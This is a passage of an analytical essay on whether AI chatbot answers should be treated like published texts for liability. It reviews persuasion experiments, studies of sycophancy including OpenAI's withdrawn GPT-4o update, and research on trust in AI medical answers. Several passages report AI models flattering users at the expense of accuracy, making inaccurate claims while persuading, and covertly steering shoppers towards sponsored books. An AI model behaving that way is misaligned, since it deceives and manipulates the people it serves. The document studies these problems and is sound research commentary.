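Defenders of the parity argument could reply that a company held responsible for using the facts it receives might collect fewer of them. It could turn off memory or refuse to read medical records, leaving users with general advice. That would be a real loss of useful speech, which is the concern of premise 5. But companies advertise these features because customers want them, so many would have a reason to make them safer instead of removing them.

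### How far premise 2 survives

The evidence supports Premise 2 fairly well for tone. Matching investors' personalities had no reliable effect on them, and in the flood experiment, warmth without personal references made the assistant less persuasive. But these conversations were short, and a familiar style might matter more after months of use.

General messages are often as persuasive as tailored ones, so critics of the parity argument can't assume that a chatbot has more influence just because it has information about the user. But the stock experiment shows that the same evidence and recommendation can have a different effect when an AI connects them to a person's life. So Premise 2 is too strong as a general rule, even if the difference is often small.

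These experiments provide the least evidence about advice fitted to a person's circumstances. If the chatbot tells the man to avoid ibuprofen because he takes warfarin, its content differs from the book's, so premise 2 does not apply. If it repeats the book's sentence, the content is the same, but he may think the chatbot has already considered his medication. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same general advice after only some had mentioned a relevant medical condition, then comparing how often each group checked with a pharmacist. If those who had mentioned a condition checked less often, premise 2 would fail in the situation where a mistake is most likely to injure someone.

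## Conversation compared with a fixed text

Most tailoring experiments compared a personalized message or chatbot with a less personal one. The debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, had no group that only read the arguments. A direct test of premise 2, that an AI answer affects people as a published text would, has to compare a conversation with a fixed text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a large scale. They used the same AI models to write short messages and to hold conversations about the same political issues.

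### The same model in conversation and in writing

The researchers ran three online experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. A total of 42,357 people took part, some more than once, giving a participant count of 76,977. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side of one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

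Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, then among OpenAI's leading models. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by an average of 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points more than the message did. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.60 points more. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

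Hackenburg and colleagues describe conversation as 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The second figure is the additional effect of conversation, 3.60 points, divided by the effect of the message, 6.9 points. The first seems to be an error, because the same calculation for GPT-4o, 2.94 divided by 6.1, gives 48%. Neither percentage measures how many more people changed their minds. If a group's average rating would otherwise have been 50, it would be about 56 after reading GPT-4o's message and about 59 after talking to GPT-4o. The percentages sound large partly because the message had a modest effect.

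The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. They emphasise that between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, but the supplement to their article shows that the message's effect lasted better. The difference from the control group was now 3.17 points for people who had talked to GPT-4o and 3.00 for those who had only read its message. Conversation's lead had almost disappeared, although the estimates are imprecise enough that it could still have been about a point.

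How much this matters depends on when people act. A political campaign gains little from a three-point lead that disappears before the election. The man with the sore knee would probably take the ibuprofen the same day, when the effect of a conversation is strongest.

### Whether the content was the same

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation in two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, on immigration and teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion, either in a single message or in a six-turn chat. It argued directly in some chats and used motivational interviewing in others, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The single messages and the direct chats had similar effects, roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach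 and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

Part of the explanation may be statistical. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed a three-point lead for conversation. But in the British experiments, conversation's lead was about half the effect of the written message. The same proportion in the American experiments would be a lead of 1.25 to 2 points, which is close to the detection limit, so conversation could have had the same proportional advantage in both countries.

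The chats were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most, and Argyle and colleagues say that longer ones might produce different results. The topics may have mattered too, since both are highly divisive in the United States. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary published alongside the British study in *Science*, Argyle (2025) points out that opinions on prominent or moralized issues are harder to change. That would reduce the effects of both messages and chats, and make any difference between them harder to detect.

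For premise 2, the most important difference is in the content. Argyle and colleagues summarised in one sentence the main argument GPT-4 made to each participant, and found that the arguments were largely the same in messages and chats. Hackenburg and colleagues did not match the content in this way, and a nine-minute conversation can contain far more than 200 words.

Premise 2 is about texts with the same content, so a defender of the parity argument could say that the American experiments are the fairer test and support the premise. A critic could answer that people ask chatbots for more and get it, rather than receiving a fixed set of arguments in instalments. Taken literally, then, Premise 2 is better supported than the British results suggest, but it leaves out much of what happens in an ordinary conversation. Even the American experiments only partly isolate the effect of conversation,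 because a one-sentence summary can't show that a message and a chat contained the same facts.

### More facts and less accuracy

In the British experiments, the researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set told it to provide many facts and pieces of evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", which involves listening at length before arguing. Across the sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

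Giving the AI information about the participant helped much less. In different versions of the experiments, the AI received people's initial opinions and written reasons, sometimes along with details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The result suggests that a profile adds little to a conversation. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of responding to the person, because an AI without a profile could still read and answer whatever the participant typed.

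Instructing the AI to concentrate on facts made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When instructed to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

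The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Argyle adds that participants were as likely to be persuaded by false information as by true. This is a problem for premise 3, about the reader's own judgment, because nobody can weigh 25 claims carefully in nine minutes. Readers of books also believe false claims, as the mushroom hunters did, but they can stop and look something up before reading on.

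A company's training choices mattered about as much as the switch from writing to conversation. Between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the training that follows the initial stage of learning from text. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. A developer can test for such changes without knowing anything about individual users, just as it can test for ignored medicines.

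### Choosing a book with a search page or a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied decisions with consequences rather than ratings of political positions. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly and randomly designated one in five of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants shopped in one of five conditions, and those who used a chatbot talked to one of five leading models.

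| Condition | How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search–Placement | A search page that listed sponsored books first, without labels | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat–Placement | A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat–Persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
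| Chat–Persuasion, Explicit | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat–Persuasion, Subtle | A chatbot with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, which gives the parity argument some support. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the rate by another 34 points. But no group saw persuasive descriptions on an ordinary search page, so we can't tell how much of the 61.2% depended on conversation and how much a well-written advertisement could have achieved.

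An advertisement would probably have struggled to do everything the chatbots did. They praised the sponsored books, but they also raised doubts about the other books a person was considering, or described them flatly. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, and also when it personalized its recommendation. The models chose their own tactics, so these links may not be causal. Still, a shopper who knows to discount enthusiastic praise may not notice that the chatbot has said little in favour of the alternatives.

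Labels and a warning reduced the rate by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't use this to judge the chatbot's arguments. A company that wants to rely on a general disclaimer has a similar problem, because users who are warned that answers may be biased or wrong still don't know which sentence to distrust.

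Most people did not feel cheated, though. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept it in each condition, with no significant differences between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and barely changed among those who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine interest in the books. Participants may instead have been easy to steer because many of the books would have suited them about equally well, whereas someone choosing a painkiller while taking warfarin has more to lose from being steered.

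### What a conversation adds

A conversation may persuade people by giving them more information, by holding their attention for longer or by answering their own objections.

Information is the explanation with the most direct support. Argyle describes a separate study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which Lin and colleagues found that AI was substantially less persuasive when they told it not to make factual claims. But information probably isn't the whole explanation. Conversations in the British experiments contained 5.6 checkable claims on average. At 0.3 points per claim, these would account for about 1.7 points of the three-point lead, even if the written message had contained no claims. This calculation is rough because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model.

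Attention is a less well-supported explanation for the extra effect of conversation. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory in psychology, people who think harder about an argument change their minds more, and for longer. A nine-minute conversation takes more thought than a message that can be read in about a minute, so the theory predicts that the extra effect should last. Yet it had almost disappeared after a month. Argyle and colleagues designed their chats to make people think harder about the arguments, but these chats had no clear advantage.

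A chatbot can ask readers about their objections, which a leaflet's writer has to guess. Suppose the man with the sore knee reads a warning about ibuprofen and dismisses it because he took the drug for years without trouble. A chatbot could explain that he wasn't taking a blood thinner then. Listening doesn't seem to be enough without a relevant reply, since motivational interviewing and deep canvassing both did poorly.

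The best evidence that this combination works comes from efforts to correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and had an AI respectfully counter those reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) describes the resulting fall in belief as large and durable, and contrasts the method with fact-checks that give everyone the same text. Conversation's advantage in the British experiments did not last. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but the effect may have lasted here because the AI addressed the evidence behind each person's belief.

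The later paper *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise such claims. This complicates premise 3, because a conversation can leave someone with more accurate beliefs but just as dependent on the next answer being right.

A law that penalised chatbots for being persuasive would also make them worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories, or at convincing the man that the warning about ibuprofen applies to him. A rule against hidden sponsorship, or a duty to test whether a model becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive, would mostly avoid this harm.

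### From political opinions to medical advice

None of these experiments compared conversation with a whole health book, and a 200-word message is a poor substitute for one. A book can contain hundreds of facts and answer many common objections, and a reader may spend hours with it. It also has a named author whose qualifications can make it more convincing. Conversation's lead over a short message could shrink or disappear against a book.

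Opinions also do not translate directly into actions. Argyle and colleagues asked how likely people were to vote for a candidate who shared the AI's position, and Salvi and colleagues recorded an actual choice of book, but neither decision carried much risk for the participant. People lose nothing by changing a rating by three points, but they may read the packet or call a pharmacist before taking a drug.

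Researchers also paid people to take part, which may exaggerate AI's influence on politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that leading AI models were more persuasive in writing than the human experts it tested, who had prepared and had incentives to win. But the most persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people may want to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long unpaid. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* gives a similar warning about the British experiments. This limitation matters less for advice, because someone with a sore knee starts the conversation himself and has a reason to finish it.

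The human experts were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cautions that AI may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts, such as a doctor writing to a patient. So a chatbot that argues better than a stranger may still be less convincing than the man's own doctor.

The AI in nearly all these conversations was also trying to change someone's mind, whereas a chatbot asked about ibuprofen usually isn't arguing for a position. The man wants pain relief and may already be inclined to take the tablets, so a sentence that sounds like a yes would be enough, without nine minutes of argument.

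## Sycophancy and the adviser who agrees with the user

In most of the persuasion experiments, an AI argued for a position the researchers had chosen. A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with what they already think. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose the man with the sore knee, who takes a blood thinner, writes that he has taken ibuprofen for years and assumes it is still fine. A sycophantic chatbot might tell him only that most adults can use ibuprofen, and mention the bleeding risk to another man on the same blood thinner who sounded worried. Both men would receive true statements, but the one about to take the tablets would not get the warning.

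### Agreement, politeness and empathy

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, notes that it can mean validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, or mirroring someone's emotions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines it narrowly as affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. The researchers ask a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief attached, and count how many more errors it makes when the belief is attached. Questions the model gets wrong both times therefore don't affect the result.

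*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader concept, "social sycophancy", which covers affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, if someone admits to doing something wrong and a chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them. Social sycophancy is harder to measure because there is often no agreed right answer.

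An adviser can be polite and empathetic without changing the advice. A kind pharmacist can sympathise with the man about his knee and still tell him not to take the tablets. An adviser can also be sycophantic without sounding warm. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people often recognise excessive flattery, but a chatbot can seem more authentic when it shifts towards their opinion in neutral language.

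A chatbot can agree with both sides of a dispute in separate conversations. *When the market asks no price* cites a test called ELEPHANT in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. A book can also flatter its readers, but it gives them all the same text. One written for people who have cut off their parents may assure every reader that they were right, but it contains no such assurance for a parent who reads it.

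### How training on approval rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains a model that has already learned to predict text. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers. It then writes answers to new prompts, and "reward signals" score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

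Some of these scores come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. People tend to think an answer is better when it agrees with them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. The reward model's training data records which answer people chose but not why, so the model can learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality. Using that reward model to train an AI then makes the AI agree with users more often, even if nobody at the company intended it.

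*Via Negativa* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That may be true, but companies can also train on other signals. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes training that prevents agreement from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic describes another approach. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships, with users who push back, then had its model Claude answer them and a second copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. The resulting model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, although Anthropic cannot tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

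Making a model less agreeable can also make it less likely to accept reliable information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Models that deferred less to users also tended to defer less to the reliable source. The man with the sore knee needs a chatbot that accepts what he says about the blood thinner but questions what he says about the ibuprofen, so making it less agreeable in general would not help him.

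### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon found the updated model strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

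The longer account adds that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. Kelley and Riedl (2026) suggest in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that memory might do this because a model with more information about a user can use it to tailor its agreement.

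OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new training signal, since both measured whether people liked the answers.

This episode matters to premise 4, about what the provider knows. As with ignored medicines, a company can test for sycophancy without information about any particular user, and OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process. A company would now struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem, which is one reason people suing AI companies have begun to allege sycophantic design. The episode also weakens premise 5, about the harm to useful speech, because OpenAI corrected the model without blocking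 any subject.

### How often models side with the user

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do much more often than people did. The reported difference is 48%, which seems to mean 48 percentage points (about 87% against 39%), because the article's chart measures it from a human rate of 39%. Both rates exclude noncommittal replies. The median model usually took no side, giving a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 questions.

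The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts in which Reddit users had voted against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts on average. In one post, reported by the technology site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit comment explained that visitors were supposed to take it home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

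Newer models may be less sycophantic, although the available measurements aren't directly comparable. Anthropic analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships, 38% for spirituality, and 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer. Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and it used ordinary conversations, whereas Cheng and colleagues selected many of their cases because the user was in the wrong.

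### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to measure the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling right and 1 to 1.5 for repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared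 with 75% of the others.

One result supports the parity argument. Some participants believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. They trusted the supposed human more, but the flattering reply affected both groups about equally. A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgments. So the effect seems to have come from the reply's content, and an advice columnist who took the letter writer's side might do the same damage.

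The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot. They compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare sycophantic and neutral chatbots, in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. A single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They did not report whether people became less willing to apologise, so this result qualifies the earlier one without refuting it.

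*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, provides a similar comparison in politics, using three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second with one instructed to challenge them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

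Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. But GPT-4o without special instructions, the version closest to what people ordinarily use, had no significant effect on extremity.

The third experiment tested the selection of facts separately from validation. Chatbots that selected facts to support people's opinions made those opinions more extreme than chatbots that selected facts against them did. When chatbots gave no facts, whether they validated or challenged people made no difference to how extreme their opinions became. Validation did make the conversations more enjoyable, and people considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This perception is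 a problem for premise 3, about the reader's own judgment, because people are unlikely to correct for a bias they don't notice.

People normally have friends and relatives who can tell them they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or use no AI. By the end, those with a sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from people close to them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

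### How agreement can mislead a rational listener

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to test whether even a perfectly rational person could go wrong in this way, without vanity or careless thinking. An ideal Bayesian revises every belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

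The simulated user starts with a 50% belief in each of two opposing claims, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round, she states one of the claims as her opinion, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. She then updates her belief. With the sycophantic chatbot, the more she believes a falsehood, the more often she states it and receives support for it.

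Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every reply. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

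They then tried two remedies. Requiring the chatbot to report only true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped a great deal. She could detect a chatbot that nearly always agreed with her, but a moderately sycophantic one still sometimes deceived her. Some risk remained even when the researchers combined the remedies. A chatbot that reported selected truths deceived the informed user more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to spot.

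A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how a source that adapts to its listener differs from a fixed text. Suppose ten studies have tested a herbal supplement for sore knees, and the supplement is useless. Each study has a 60% chance of getting the right answer, and four find that it works while six find that it doesn't. Two readers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it works, but one asks about it hopefully and the other doubtfully. Each assumes that the studies they hear about are a fair sample of the evidence. Each favourable study therefore multiplies their odds that the supplement works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5.

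| Source | What it reports | Hopeful reader's belief that it works | Doubtful reader's belief that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced leaflet | All ten studies | 31% | 31% |
| Enthusiast's book | The four favourable studies | 84% | 84% |
| Sycophantic chatbot | Whichever studies support the reader's hunch | 84% | 8% |

After the leaflet, the odds are 1.5⁴ divided by 1.5⁶, or about 0.44 to 1, which is a probability of 31%. With only the four favourable studies, the odds are about 5 to 1, or 84%. The book therefore misleads the hopeful reader exactly as much as the chatbot does. But the doubtful reader gets the same four studies from the book, so anyone who knows about the other six can point out the omission to everyone. The chatbot makes each reader more confident in their own hunch, and neither reader sees what the chatbot told the other.

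The simulation shows that this can happen to a rational person, not that it often does. The simulated user gets evidence only from the chatbot, while real people also talk to doctors and read the news. Chandra and colleagues suggest that today's models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of replies, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. That range is probably too high for ordinary conversation, because the tests measured how models reacted when a user disputed an answer, and counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one as sycophantic.

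### Choosing a congenial source

Defenders of the parity argument can reply that people have always sought out those who agree with them. They buy books by authors they like, listen to hosts who share their politics and confide in friends who take their side. Chandra and colleagues themselves mention subordinates who tell powerful people what they want to hear, and teenagers who deepen each other's gloom by endlessly validating it. Nobody thinks a radio host owes damages for having a like-minded audience. Many people also want agreement from chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them.

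The reply works for someone who knowingly picks a flatterer. Someone who buys the enthusiast's book can see from the cover what the author thinks and allow for it, but a chatbot user usually expects an answer about the world and may not realise that the hopeful tone of their question has changed it. The chatbot also keeps adapting after the user has chosen it. Even a congenial author will sooner or later write something that a loyal reader dislikes, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can drop the point as soon as the user objects.

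Experiments could measure how much sycophancy adds to people's ordinary habit of choosing sources they agree with. A good experiment would assign one group to a sycophantic chatbot, let a second choose from articles with visible slants, give a third a balanced leaflet and leave a fourth without advice. None of these studies has all four groups.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) comes closest to comparing a chatbot with published advice. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, beginning with the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Participants then saw more examples. Of those whose examples came from a random list fixed in advance, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those whose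 examples came from GPT-5.1 without special instructions. The GPT-5.1 group also became about as overconfident as people using a chatbot told to be agreeable.

Agreement explains only part of this large advantage for fixed content. When the AI was told to give examples that contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, about half as many as with the fixed list. The list may have worked well mainly because its examples were varied. Narrow examples are also a bigger handicap in this puzzle than they would be in most real decisions.

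The best evidence for the parity side comes from a study that included a group that received no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give away and how to forecast the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the choices of those who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

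Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The likely explanation is that even a chatbot that gives eight arguments in favour and five against supplies some objections the person hadn't considered. A more sycophantic version lost most of this benefit, but it did not make people significantly more extreme than having no chat at all. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' result if people like some validation but not an unlimited amount. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy showed no clear upward trend over time.

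Critics therefore can't assume that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse informed than no advice would. But premise 2 compares an AI answer with a published text, and this study had no group that read one. A balanced leaflet with all thirteen arguments might have helped people more. Participants received incentives for their choices, but the tasks came from economics research, and people probably had less pride at stake in them than in a quarrel with a sister or a belief they had developed with a chatbot over months.

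The case for liability is easier to make for medical facts than for quarrels. A court would struggle to decide how far a chatbot should have sided with someone against his sister, and a company that feared being wrong might refuse to discuss families at all. But the risk of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner is the same whatever answer the user hopes for. A company could therefore give its model the same medication list twice, once with a hopeful question and once with a worried one, and check whether the bleeding warning appears in both replies.

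## Perceived authority and how readily people rely on AI advice

The man with the sore knee has to decide whether to believe what a chatbot tells him about ibuprofen. His decision depends partly on the chatbot's perceived authority, or how expert and trustworthy it seems to him.

Researchers can ask people how much they trust an adviser. They can also observe whether people rely on the adviser, which means acting or deciding based on the advice instead of their own assessment. Neither shows whether the trust is warranted, because that depends on how often the adviser is right about that kind of question.

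People's stated opinions of AI advice are often a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personal references changed people's rankings without changing how trustworthy they thought the AI was. The same article cites a study of radiologists who thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as AI, but relied on it just as much. In the flood experiment, where an assistant argued against expert advice, Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more.

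### What makes a book or a chatbot seem expert

Someone choosing a health book can look at the author's qualifications, the publisher's reputation and the reviews. These signals can mislead readers, as they misled the mushroom hunters. But they come from outside the text, and a reviewer who spots a mistake can warn every reader.

A chatbot's user mostly sees the answer itself, which arrives within seconds in fluent, confident and apparently neutral prose. The user may also remember that earlier answers were right. A quick, clear explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because people who don't know the answer tend to hesitate, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

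Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right AI answers from wrong ones. They showed 301 Americans questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations would have put more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants did not see, would have been higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

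Following the model was still a reasonable choice for these participants. They gave the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. People who know little about a subject may do better by trusting an imperfect adviser than by trusting themselves, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

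Those models are old, but newer ones also guess when they don't have the answer. In autumn 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that some leading models do this much more often than others. Someone who has learned that one chatbot's confident answers are usually right may therefore be wrong to assume the same of another's.

### Trust in medical and legal answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions, with doctors' replies, from the health website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers then asked 96 people to imagine being the patient and rate a selection of replies without knowing who had written them.

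| Source of the reply | Share of ratings that called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' replies. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' replies, and the differences in their willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

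The result is less alarming than the article's title suggests. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it correct. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI, which seems to have made them harsher. When six other physicians rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the doctors had typed their replies carelessly, and participants found those replies harder to understand. The experiment is better evidence that people judge medical advice by how well it reads than that they trust dangerous advice from AI.

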